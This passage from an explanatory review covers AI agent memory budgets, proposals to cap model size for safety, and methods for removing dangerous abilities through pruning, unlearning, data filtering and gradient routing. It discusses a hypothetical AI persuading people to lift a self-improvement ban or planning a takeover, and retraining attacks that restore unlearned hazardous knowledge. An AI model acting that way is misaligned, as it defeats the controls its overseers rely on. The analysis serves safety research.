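| Oldest first | 34.5 | 59.6 | 27.1 | 17.5 | 5,650 |
| Summaries by a language model (ACON) | 26.2 | 57.9 | 16.7 | 4.8 | 5,120 |
| LRE | 41.1 | 73.7 | 37.5 | 14.3 | 6,910 |

LRE completed 69 tasks overall, compared with 74 for the full history. It completed nine more easy tasks, perhaps because a shorter history contains fewer distractions. The memory limit reduced ability most on hard tasks, where LRE completed 11 fewer than the full history and did slightly worse even than deleting the oldest steps.

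LRE also shortens prompts less than its budget implies, because the budget excludes the instructions, the task and the five most recent steps. Its largest prompts were on average only 25% smaller than those with the full history. The comparison with ACON is not quite fair, because ACON by default kept only the most recent step in full. When Lia and Mazumder set it to keep five, ACON's accuracy recovered, but its largest prompts reached 35,200 tokens, compared with 16,500 for LRE.

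### Forgetting rules based on human memory

In the late nineteenth century, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that people forget new material quickly at first and then more slowly. Several agent memories imitate his forgetting curve by giving each item a retention score such as

retention = e^(−λt),

where t is the time since the agent last used the item and λ is the rate of decay.

If every item decays at the same rate, the curve doesn't affect which items the agent deletes. The agent always deletes the least recently used item, because that item has the lowest score. The curve matters only if important items decay more slowly, and then which items are deleted depends mainly on how the system judges importance.

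In tests on long conversations, Lia and Mazumder measured how often each rule ranked a passage that a later question needed above one that it didn't. Random ordering would score 0.5. A decay rule of this type and a plain preference for recent passages both scored 0.527 on one benchmark and 0.478 on the other. LRE scored 0.708 and 0.829. A simple measure based on word frequencies scored 0.752 on the first benchmark, better than LRE, but 0.414 on the second, worse than chance.

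Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FSFM*, combine a forgetting curve with scores for how often an item has been used and how relevant it is. Their system deletes low-scoring items, which they compare to synaptic pruning. They work at China Mobile and tested the system on records from the company's own assistant. They report that it improved memory efficiency by 30%, made retrieval 1.31 times faster and removed all hazardous content. It kept more than 70% of the high-value content, so it may have deleted nearly 30% of it. The comparison to synaptic pruning is loose, because a synapse has no text that a program could check for relevance or danger.

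### Summarising instead of deleting

An agent can also consolidate its notes. In Mem0, for example, a language model extracts facts from a conversation and decides for each one whether to add it, update an existing fact, delete one or do nothing. This can remove a lot of repetition, but if the model draws a wrong conclusion and stores it, the agent may rely on it in every later session.

In *Retain or Consolidate?*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested when condensing notes works better than keeping them whole. They gave a language model the notes it needed to answer a question, either whole or condensed, and set limits on their total length ranging from 32 to 256 tokens. A typical note was 59 tokens long.

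With a budget of 32 tokens, the model answered 52.0% of questions correctly from an abstract of the notes and 4.0% from the original notes. At 256 tokens, all the original notes fitted within the budget for 85.3% of the questions, and accuracy was 8 to 11 percentage points higher with the originals than with any kind of condensed note. The 8-point lead over abstracts was just within the range that chance could explain. On a second benchmark with shorter notes, condensing lost its advantage at only 64 tokens, so whether it helps depends on how long the notes are relative to the budget.

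The results at 128 tokens help explain the reversal. Abstracts raised accuracy by 34 points when some of the original notes did not fit, but when all of them fitted, abstracts lowered it by 4 points and merged notes lowered it by 14.5. Condensing helps when it makes room for evidence that would otherwise be left out, but it does harm when it replaces exact details that already fitted.

The condensed notes did better at 32 tokens partly because the originals had to be included whole or not at all, so the model often received no evidence. Including only the most useful sentence from each original might have worked much better. Kang and colleagues also condensed the notes after using the question to identify the relevant ones, whereas an agent that condenses its notes overnight has to do so before it knows what it will need.

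Repeated summarising adds to the loss. In Colaco and Lahjouji's second experiment, an agent read a long document containing 12 facts and regularly condensed its working memory. When each summary replaced the previous memory, the agent recalled only 33% to 56% of the facts at the end, and it did worst when it summarised most often. When it stored the original passages in an archive and retrieved the relevant one for each question, recall stayed near 95%. The budget that Colaco and Lahjouji describe as the same for both methods covers only working memory. The archive kept the whole document, so total storage was not limited in the same way.

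### When the budget shrinks and comes back

An operator might temporarily reduce an agent's memory to save money. Wu and Huang (2026), in *CrystalMem*, tested whether the agent's ability returns when the memory is restored. They ran agents in seven environments, including long conversations, web tasks and simulated household chores. They cut the storage budget in steps from 100% to 25% and then raised it back to 100%. The table shows average scores out of 100 at the end of the cycle and how far they were below the starting scores.

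| Method | Final score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| No limit at any time | 58.8 | – |
| CrystalMem | 57.4 | 0.5 |
| Reversible compression (R³Mem) | 52.8 | 5.2 |
| Keep the most valuable notes (CURATOR) | 51.3 | 6.6 |
| Gradual compression modelled on human memory | 47.7 | 10.1 |
| Extract and merge facts (Mem0) | 45.6 | 12.3 |
| Delete the least recently used | 40.5 | 17.6 |
| Delete at random | 40.0 | 17.9 |

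In a separate comparison of five methods, agents using the four existing ones ended the cycle with 71% to 89% of their original ability, even though they had all their storage back. They didn't get their deleted notes back, and they had encountered only some of that information again. An agent's ability therefore depends on how small its storage budget has been as well as how large it is now.

Wu and Huang also proved a minimum loss for any method that either keeps a note unchanged or deletes it:

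expected loss ≥ the sum of u × (1 − p) over all deleted notes,

where u is the ability the agent loses without the note, and p is the highest possible chance that it will meet the same information again before the cycle ends. If an agent deletes 50 notes worth 0.2 points each, and each has at most a 25% chance of coming up again, it loses at least 7.5 points on average. The proof assumes that the separate losses add up, so if two notes contain the same fact, their values of u have to allow for the overlap.

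CrystalMem avoids this minimum by shrinking notes before it deletes any. Each note is in one of four forms, from the full text to a minimal trace. When the budget falls, the system first shortens the notes that free the most space for the least loss of value. When the budget rises, a language model rewrites shortened notes from what remains of them and from related notes, using at most 10% as much computation as the agent's normal work. A check rejects any rewrite that lacks the key facts the system saved when it shortened the note. It rejected 27.5% of rewrites from minimal traces. When Wu and Huang allowed no computation for rewriting, the loss rose to 6.5 points, about the same as CURATOR's.

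Rewriting can't recover a detail that is missing from everything the system has kept. The model can fill some gaps from its general knowledge, but it can't work out a random access token. The check confirms that the saved facts are present, but not that everything else in the new version is true. If an operator has cheap storage elsewhere, it is simpler to move the notes there while space is short and copy them back afterwards.

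The same experiments show that halving an agent's storage need not halve its ability. In all seven environments, CrystalMem with half the storage scored at least as high as CURATOR with all of it, and CURATOR was the strongest of the methods that keep or delete whole notes. Every system stayed within its byte limit, but the limit's effect on ability depended heavily on how the system used the space.

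### Limits in Anthropic's products

Unlike the Forgetron, which drops its oldest examples, Anthropic's hosted memory store, whose limits the first section described, rejects new memories when it is full. New information is then lost unless the agent can fit it into an existing entry or someone deletes an old one.

Claude Code's detailed notes work more like the archive in Colaco and Lahjouji's experiment, because the agent can open the originals when it needs them for a task.

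Anthropic advises developers to delete files that haven't been read for a long time. This amounts to least-recently-used eviction, which did hardly better than random deletion in Wu and Huang's tests. Those tests cut the store to a quarter of its size, so an occasional clear-out should do less damage. But an old note can be the only copy of something the agent needs, and developers can avoid that risk by archiving unread files instead of deleting them.

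## Whether limits on size limit capability

Some writers on AI safety want to limit a system's abilities by limiting its size. They argue that an AI with no more storage and computing power than a person would be easier to control.

### Stunting

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "stunting" for limiting an AI's abilities by, for example, running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory or restricting the information that reaches it. He argues that a system stunted too little may be clever enough to find a way to make itself more intelligent, while one stunted too much is just unintelligent software.

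### Human-scale hardware

Trazzi and Yampolskiy quantify the idea, starting with estimates of the brain's storage and processing. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each, or 5 × 10^14 synapses. Assuming one bit per synapse, they estimate that it stores at most 10^15 bits. For processing, they use Bostrom's maximum of 10^17 operations per second. They say the storage figure is rough because neuroscientists don't know how synapses encode information.

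They want an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broad human-level abilities) to have far less storage than this, since it might store information more compactly than a brain does. They suggest 10^7 bits, or "about 10Mb", and cite Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. But in the passage they quote, Turing expected a machine to need up to 10^9 bits to imitate a person in conversation. He mentioned 10^7 only as an amount that was practical with 1950 technology.

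Trazzi and Yampolskiy call anything above "10 Gb" unsafe because the compressed text of English Wikipedia takes up about 12 Gb, and a system with constant access to it might be superintelligent in the quality of its thinking. They use units loosely. Ten million bits is 10 megabits, or 1.25 megabytes, but the comparison with Wikipedia makes sense only in gigabytes. They also estimate that brain-scale storage would cost $50,000, but they apply a disk price per gigabyte to a number of gigabits, and the correct figure is about $6,250.

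They would also slow the system's access to its memory. A long-term store would hold everything it knows, and a short-term store would hold only two or three pointers to items in the long-term store. Retrieval would have to be slower than human recall, though they can't say how fast human recall is. The system would also take longer to decide when there was more uncertainty among the options, as people do.

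These limits don't help if the system can rewrite itself or buy computing power online, so Trazzi and Yampolskiy add a ban on self-improvement, which developers would program in directly or enforce by encrypting the system's code. They think the AI could not persuade someone to lift the ban, because it would be no more intelligent than a person. But that assumes the other limits have already worked, and people of ordinary intelligence often persuade one another to break rules. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also suggest building in human biases. For example, an AI that underestimates how long its plans will take might fail to plan a takeover.

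They acknowledge that limits on hardware mainly restrict speed, so a slow system could still think better than people do. They also say that counting operations isn't enough, because an AGI's methods might be much more efficient than the brain's. They concede that a ban on self-improvement may be very hard to enforce, and that general intelligence may be impossible under such tight constraints. They also assume that AGI will come from neural networks that emulate the brain, and they say their design can't lead to a safe superintelligence. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) still presents "artificial stupidity" as one of two long-term approaches to AI safety.

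Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, uses "bounded alignment" to mean that almost everyone an agent affects finds its conduct acceptable almost all the time. He proposes no limit on growth, and counts open-ended, lifelong learning among the things a useful agent needs. He recommends designing agents so that they and people can understand each other's minds, building in traits that make agents easier to align, and teaching values from the start of training.

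### What fits under the caps

A model with 14 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 56 billion bits, or 7 gigabytes. The table shows how many 4-bit parameters would fit under each reading of Trazzi and Yampolskiy's figures.

| Storage limit | Parameters at 4 bits each |
|---|---|
| 10 megabits | 2.5 million |
| 10 megabytes | 20 million |
| 10 gigabits | 2.5 billion |
| 10 gigabytes | 20 billion |
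| Brain, upper estimate (10^15 bits) | 250 trillion |

A human-scale limit is very generous. The largest open model in the tests for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* has 1.6 trillion parameters, far below the 250 trillion in the last row. A human-scale limit on processing power wouldn't be much of a constraint either. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) estimates that running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. At 50 tokens a second, the 14-billion-parameter model would need 1.4 trillion operations a second, about 1/70,000 of the brain estimate.

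Models near this size can already do a good deal of office and programming work. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026) reports one developer's tests of three versions of Google's Gemma 4 on a laptop. Without written reasoning, the versions with 12 billion and 26 billion parameters each passed 84 of 87 checks, and the smallest passed 80. The checks included calling tools, extracting data from sentences, writing short functions and reading screenshots. Precise work was less reliable. The smallest model, the only one to take this test, solved two of six problems that required a text-matching pattern. Most of the 87 checks were routine and the scores were close to the maximum, so they are of little use for comparing these models with much larger ones.

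Alibaba's Qwen team claims that its 27-billion-parameter model beats its previous 397-billion-parameter model on all major coding benchmarks (Willison 2026, *Qwen3.6-27B*). The new model's files take up 55.6 gigabytes, about a fifteenth of the older model's 807. However, the older model uses only 17 billion of its parameters for any one token, while the new one uses all 27 billion, so computation per token has risen by more than half. The benchmark results are also the Qwen team's own. In TNW's *Alibaba’s new small model runs on a laptop*, a report on another release, an outside tester warns that his nine tasks were too few for a verdict.

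### Measuring capability per parameter

Comparisons over several years need a common scale. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define the density of a model as

density = effective size / actual size,

where the effective size is the number of parameters that a standard reference design would need for the same test score. If a model has 4 billion parameters but scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3.

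To estimate effective size, Xiao and colleagues first trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on varying amounts of text. They fitted a curve for how the loss on test answers falls as models and training data grow:

loss = a/N^α + b/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. A second curve, fitted to well-trained models, converts loss into test scores. To find a model's effective size, the researchers work backwards from its score to a loss, and from that loss to a value of N, with D fixed at a trillion tokens.

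They applied this to 29 open models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Llama-1, which Meta released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. If the Llama figure holds for its largest version, which has 65 billion parameters, that version had an effective size below 6.5 billion. MiniCPM-3, released less than two years later, had an effective size of about 12 billion with only 4 billion parameters, few enough to fit on a phone.

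The journal version of the study covers 51 models up to April 2025 and finds that density doubles every 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, density would rise 116-fold in two years, and a 14-billion-parameter model from late 2026 would match a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from late 2024. This is a guess, because it extends the trend a year and a half beyond the data.

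The method has other weak points. The reference models are tiny, so estimating a large model's effective size means extending a curve far past the sizes it was fitted to. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that some developers train on material resembling the test questions, which inflates scores. And much of the gain came from longer training on better text. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. This raised capability per parameter but took more computation.

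Later estimates depend heavily on the choice of tests. AIMultiple, an industry-analysis site, divides the benchmark scores of 99 models by the resources they use, including price and training compute as well as parameters. Its index rose 4.6-fold between 2024 and 2025 on a set of advanced benchmarks, but only 48% on the site's standard set. The index then doubled in 2026. These gains are all smaller than the nearly 11-fold yearly rise that a doubling every 3.5 months would mean. The two studies measure different things, since one tracks the best model at each date and the other takes yearly averages, but both find that models are achieving more with the resources they use.

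### Facts take up room

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* criticizes the densing law because its benchmarks leave out obscure facts. A better training method can teach a skill such as addition with fewer parameters, but the year in which an obscure museum opened can't be worked out from a rule. If the museum could plausibly have opened in any of 500 years, storing the right one takes about 9 bits, whatever the model's design.

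The study tested this by giving models 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Some of the hardest required naming a little-known computer scientist's field and a paper, system or colleague connected with them. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy.

Release date made almost no difference to accuracy among models of the same size. If factual knowledge followed the densing law, accuracy would have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month, but the measured rise was 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The predicted rate also implies that each doubling in size adds about 4.5 points, so a model 100 times larger would score about 30 points higher.

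The test may exaggerate the link with size because its designer discarded any question that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one got right, on the grounds that such questions were probably ambiguous. This tends to keep the questions on which bigger models do better. The result still fits the finding that language models store only a few bits per parameter. It also fits results from models that combine many specialised parts and use only some of them for each token. In these models, the total number of parameters predicted factual knowledge better than the number used per token.

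### Borrowing from a larger model

Distillation lets a small model benefit from a large one's training. Suppose a training sentence ends with "dog". In ordinary training, the small model learns only that "dog" was the right word. In distillation, a large teacher model might assign 70% to "dog", 20% to "puppy" and 10% to "cat", and the small model learns to reproduce those probabilities, which indicate how reasonable the other words were. Developers can also train the small model on whole solutions that the teacher has written.

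Distillation doesn't pack all of the teacher's ability into fewer parameters. Xiao and colleagues compared several pruned or distilled models with the larger models they came from, and only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than its parent. They suspect that the others had too little training. Distillation can still be useful when the small model has a lower density than its parent, because it may be better than a model of the same size trained without a teacher.

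The effect of a size cap depends heavily on which models it covers, because small models can be trained to imitate larger ones, a process called distillation. If a regulator limits only the size of models that people may run, developers can still train larger models and use them to teach the small ones. A cap on every model would rule this out.

### More computation for each answer

A small model can also make up for its size by using more computation when it answers, known as test-time compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish between reasoning in sequence, where the model writes out intermediate results and builds on them, and making many separate attempts.

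If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts, but extra attempts don't help if its chance of success is zero. Something also has to pick out the right answer, which is easy for code that a program can test and much harder for an essay or a business plan.

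Sequential reasoning can help on tasks where increasing a model's size alone does not. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite experiments in which models gained abilities on such tasks by writing out their reasoning. They also cite AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which was far stronger when it searched through possible moves than when its network chose a move directly, even though the network had the same parameters in both cases.

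Accuracy typically rises with the logarithm of computation, so the returns diminish. If ten times the computation adds ten points, the next ten points require ten times as much again. More reasoning can also make results worse. In the laptop tests, it raised the smallest Gemma model's score on database questions from five out of eight to eight out of eight, but the largest model went from writing ten correct functions out of ten in 51 seconds to five out of ten in 14 minutes.

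A cap on total memory restricts the length of a single chain of reasoning more than the number of attempts. Suppose a system is limited to 10 gigabytes and its weights take up 7. With a key-value cache like the one in the previous section's example, the other 3 gigabytes would hold about 23,000 tokens of text and reasoning. Attempts run one after another can reuse that space, so only time limits their number.

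### Tools and outside memory

A small model can compensate for poor recall by looking things up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites work by Mallen and colleagues in which models were unreliable on less popular facts but succeeded when they could retrieve them. The smallest Gemma model passed all 14 checks on calling tools, so even a model of that size can use a search engine. It could also ask a larger model for help. Minai expects many future agents to be small and independent, and to consult large models in the cloud as people consult the internet. A cap on the size of the agent's own file would not affect the large models it consults.

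*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that a language model with fixed weights can, in theory, simulate any computer program if it has an unlimited external read-write memory. Schuurmans used Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

In the construction, the model simulates a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program written on its memory tape. The machine has 15 internal states and two symbols. At each step, its current state and the symbol it reads determine which symbol it writes, which way it moves along the tape and which state it enters next. Prompts give the model these rules, the model works out each step, and the outside memory stores the tape. The model has to handle only 30 combinations of state and symbol correctly.

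For the same reason, the result gives little information about the model's intelligence. A table with 30 rows could do the same job. The program on the tape determines what is computed, and somebody has to write it. The result does establish that no limit on the model's size can rule out any particular computation as long as the outside memory can grow. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) goes further and shows that a model can simulate a universal machine without a separate memory if its written reasoning can grow without limit, because the text then serves as the memory.

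If a system's total memory is limited to M bits, counting weights, cache, notes and anything else it can write to, it has at most 2^M possible states. Schuurmans points out that a deterministic model limited to texts of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, and so has the same weakness as the one-byte learner described earlier. If such a machine runs long enough without new input, it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself.

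This limit is real but remote. Even 10 megabits allow so many states that writing out their number takes about three million digits. Many demanding tasks also need much more time than memory. A program that looks ten moves ahead in a game with 30 options at every turn has about 590 trillion possible sequences of moves to consider, but if it follows one sequence at a time, it has to store only the current sequence and the best result so far.

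### What a size cap holds back

In the formula that Xiao and colleagues fitted, for a given training method, more training data reduces the term b/D^β, but a/N^α stays the same if a cap keeps N from increasing. Past a certain point, a capped model gains almost nothing from further training, while a larger one can still improve. Llama-3.1, with 405 billion parameters, was among the most capable open models that Xiao and colleagues tested, though it wasn't the densest.

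Better methods make models of a given size more capable, so the same cap then permits a more capable model. Developers can usually apply these improvements to larger models too, so a capped model may remain less capable than the largest models of its time while surpassing those of a few years earlier. The cap still has an effect if the danger depends on how a system compares with its rivals, but it gives little protection against a particular skill, such as writing malicious software, once a model within the cap can have that skill.

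Size also limits how much a system can know without looking it up. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate for models compressed to 4 bits, the 14-billion-parameter model would hold about 1.2 gigabytes of facts. Without access to outside sources, such a system would lack most obscure details and could not work them out by reasoning. That might matter for a dangerous task that depends on rare technical data, but much less for one that depends on general skill.

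A very low cap would limit nearly every capability. Most of the reference models that Xiao and colleagues trained, which had up to 828 million parameters, did no better than random guessing on the benchmarks. Their training was limited, so these results don't establish the smallest useful size for a model. Still, Trazzi and Yampolskiy's cap of 10 megabits would allow only 2.5 million parameters at 4 bits each, less than half as many as the smallest of those models had. A cap of 10 gigabytes would allow models that already write working code. Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose no test for finding a size in between that would keep a system useful but harmless, and any such size would shrink as training methods improved.

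## Removing particular abilities from a model

Some researchers try to remove a single ability, such as detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, without otherwise changing the model or capping its size. Developers can delete the neurons most active when the model uses that ability, train the finished model to lose it, leave the relevant text out of the training data, or confine the ability during training to parameters that they later delete.

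Researchers usually test these methods on a forget set of examples, which covers the unwanted ability, and a retain set, which covers what the model should keep. A good method lowers performance on the forget set and preserves it on the retain set. Researchers also measure how much retraining brings the ability back, because anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. A model that has only stopped showing an ability usually regains it much faster than a model that never had it would learn it.

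### Deleting the neurons behind a skill

Selective pruning, which *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) introduced, gives each neuron a score:

score = importance for the forget set / (importance for the retain set + ε).

Importance measures how far the neuron's activity departs from zero, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The method deletes the neurons with the highest scores. Suppose the forget set is computer code and the retain set is ordinary prose. A neuron with an importance of 0.9 for code and 0.1 for prose scores about 9, while one with 2.0 for code and 1.6 for prose scores about 1.25. The second neuron is more active on code, but the method deletes the first because losing the second would also damage the model's prose.

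Shared neurons of this kind are common. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so it must spread features over many neurons and use each neuron for several features. In a toy case with two neurons and three skills, the first skill might use one neuron, the second the other, and the third both. Deleting both neurons to remove the third skill would also destroy the other two. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) criticises pruning-based removal because its effect on a model's overall capabilities is unknown.

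Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, had the opposite aim of keeping one skill and discarding the rest. They trained each small network on two unrelated families of artificial puzzles, in which the task was to tell whether chosen digits in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. They then deleted the neurons that mattered least to the first family, removing as many as they could while a little retraining could still restore performance on that family. Often they could still recover some performance on the second family too. How entangled the two families were depended heavily on the network's random starting weights.

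A penalty made the separation cleaner. Before pruning, Michaud and colleagues trained the network further on the first family alone, minimising

error + λ × the sum over neurons of √(the sum of the neuron's squared weights).

This penalty pushes whole neurons towards zero, whereas a penalty on individual weights would leave scattered zeros. Afterwards the researchers could prune more neurons, and they could not recover the second family at any level of sparsity.

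Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to specialise it in Python code. For a given model size and a fixed amount of data, pruning and retraining gave better predictions of Python code than distilling a small model or training one from scratch. But after moderate retraining, deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting those that scored lowest for Python, so the scores had apparently not identified a separate group of Python neurons. They tested the pruned model only on Python, so they did not establish that it had lost its other abilities.

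### Pruned concepts in new places

Retraining can also rebuild a pruned skill in neurons that previously did something else. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter model, after training it to pick out names of people, places and organisations. They ranked its neurons by how distinctively each responded to place names and deleted the top half.

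The model's F1 score, which combines the share of names it finds with the share of its answers that are right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the original training set of about 15,000 sentences, the score had risen to 0.915, and after eight it reached 0.928. Neurons sensitive to place names had been most common in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. One neuron that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" now also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

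Lo and colleagues retrained the model on the same labelled examples that had taught it the skill. The fast recovery therefore shows that other neurons could take over the skill, but not that they already held it before retraining. A result from a second model, DistilGPT2, also casts doubt on the ranking. Deleting the top-ranked half of its neurons lowered its score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. In that model, the ranking clearly did not identify the neurons the task depended on most.

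### Unlearning by further training

Unlearning by further training changes the weights without deleting any. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared three versions:

- Gradient Difference minimises the loss on the retain set minus the loss on the forget set, so the model gets better at one and worse at the other.
- Maximising Entropy trains the model to spread its guesses evenly over all possible next tokens when it reads forget-set text.
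- Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activity on forget-set text towards a random direction, and keeps its activity on other text close to what it was.

These methods need few labelled examples, but they vary in how much they damage the abilities the model is meant to keep. In one test, Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division from a small model while keeping addition and subtraction. With Maximising Entropy, the model solved 80% of the addition and subtraction problems and 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems. With RMU, the figures were 62% and 6.8%.

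Knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove often remains in the model. A common test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes work by Jakub Łucki and colleagues that restored an unlearned model's accuracy on the biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning, without changing its weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% when models unlearned with earlier methods were retrained. Even retraining on a harmless, unrelated task can undo unlearning.

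*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* proposes a version of unlearning that also alters less prominent patterns in the model's internal activity, because retraining reverses those changes less easily. The paper measures recovery only on facts left out of the retraining data, so a high score suggests that the model still held those facts after unlearning. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the paper reports markedly lower accuracy after retraining with its method than with others.

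Lee and colleagues showed why a model's answers are poor evidence that an ability has been removed. They trained a model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of the English-only model on text in both languages. In retraining tests of 500 steps, the bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A new network with random weights, trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Since the new network and the bilingual model had nearly the same outputs, the difference in speed came from what the bilingual model's original weights still contained.

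One possible remedy is to unlearn first and then distil the resulting model into a new network. The new network copies the wanted behaviour but never receives the old weights. In some tests, it was almost as resistant to retraining as a model that had never seen the unwanted data.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

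(1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise,

where β sets the size of the noise. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 only noise is left. Higher values of α made the removal more durable but the repair more costly. At the strongest setting, the method matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. The result on an existing model, Gemma-2-2B, was less impressive. With α at 0.25 the model resisted retraining better, but its score on MMLU was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired it with too little data, only 0.015% of the size of its original training set.

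### Leaving the data out

Developers can instead filter the training data so that the model never learns the ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document with two or more terms from a list of warning words, or 8–9% of documents. A weaker version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

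O'Brien and colleagues first had to correct WMDP's biology test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model judges each answer separately. In that format, models trained on filtered data scored at about chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

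The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology. O'Brien and colleagues report that this was more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after training. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material. Adding false biology to the training data, which the researchers had hoped would help further, often raised the models' scores.

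Removing whole documents also discards harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous field. In their strictest version, a placeholder replaces each medical token and the model never learns to predict it. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text as well as a token-filtered model, and about a thirtieth to match a document-filtered one.

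The largest model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one of its answers called bone cysts "a type of bacteria". It also did slightly worse on biology, the nearest subject, but not on other sciences or the humanities. After the same refusal training, the strictest version refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, although Rathi and Radford had expected that a model ignorant of medicine might be hard to train to refuse them. The document-filtered model had trouble telling medical questions from ordinary ones, and refused many ordinary requests as well.

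Retraining this 1.8-billion-parameter model to match the unfiltered model on medical text took Rathi and Radford 13 times as many tokens as retraining a model unlearned with RMU. For a model trained with document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many as for RMU. With every method, larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training, but the decline was steeper for RMU. It is therefore uncertain how well filtering would resist retraining in models as large as today's leading ones.

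Filtering may also remove the simpler skills that a useful skill builds on. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on a puzzle that combined four simpler ones. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of 40 networks learned the combination when the training data included the simpler puzzles, but none did when it contained only the combination. The researchers call the task contrived and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from books. Still, some wanted and unwanted skills share much of their material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of attacking and defending computer systems, and lists whether filtering can separate them as an open question. It is also unclear when a model might acquire a dangerous ability from data that every filter would let through.

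### Confining a skill to removable parameters

Filters make mistakes, and a document that slips through can teach the model what the developer wanted to leave out. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed a method that tolerates some of these mistakes by steering the unwanted skill into a chosen part of the network during training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested an improved version on a model of 254 million parameters, which they trained on English Wikipedia. In each block of the network, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. Training followed three rules:

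1. Articles labelled as biology change only the reserved parameters.
2. For a sample of other articles, the network runs with the reserved parameters switched off, so it learns to work without them.
3. All remaining articles train the whole network as usual.

Shilov and colleagues set the reserved parameters to zero after training. This avoids the problem that makes pruning fail, because the developer chooses where the skill will be stored before training can spread it across the network.

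The method also removes much of what a model learns from text that should have been labelled but wasn't. In a separate test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. Once the labelled Spanish had shaped the reserved parameters, the unlabelled Spanish mostly changed those parameters too. If they had instead filtered out only the labelled Spanish before training, the model would have learned from all of the unlabelled text.

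However, the Wikipedia model learned everything else more slowly, as if it had been trained with about 5% less computation. The filtered models had no such loss on general topics, but the stricter filter also removed material on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, so models trained with it were weaker in those fields.

Shilov and colleagues then retrained each version until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. The last column compares the amount of retraining with those 137 million tokens.

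| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover | Share of the biology in the original data |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 9% |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million | 62% |
| Filtering out biology and related fields | 92 million | 67% |
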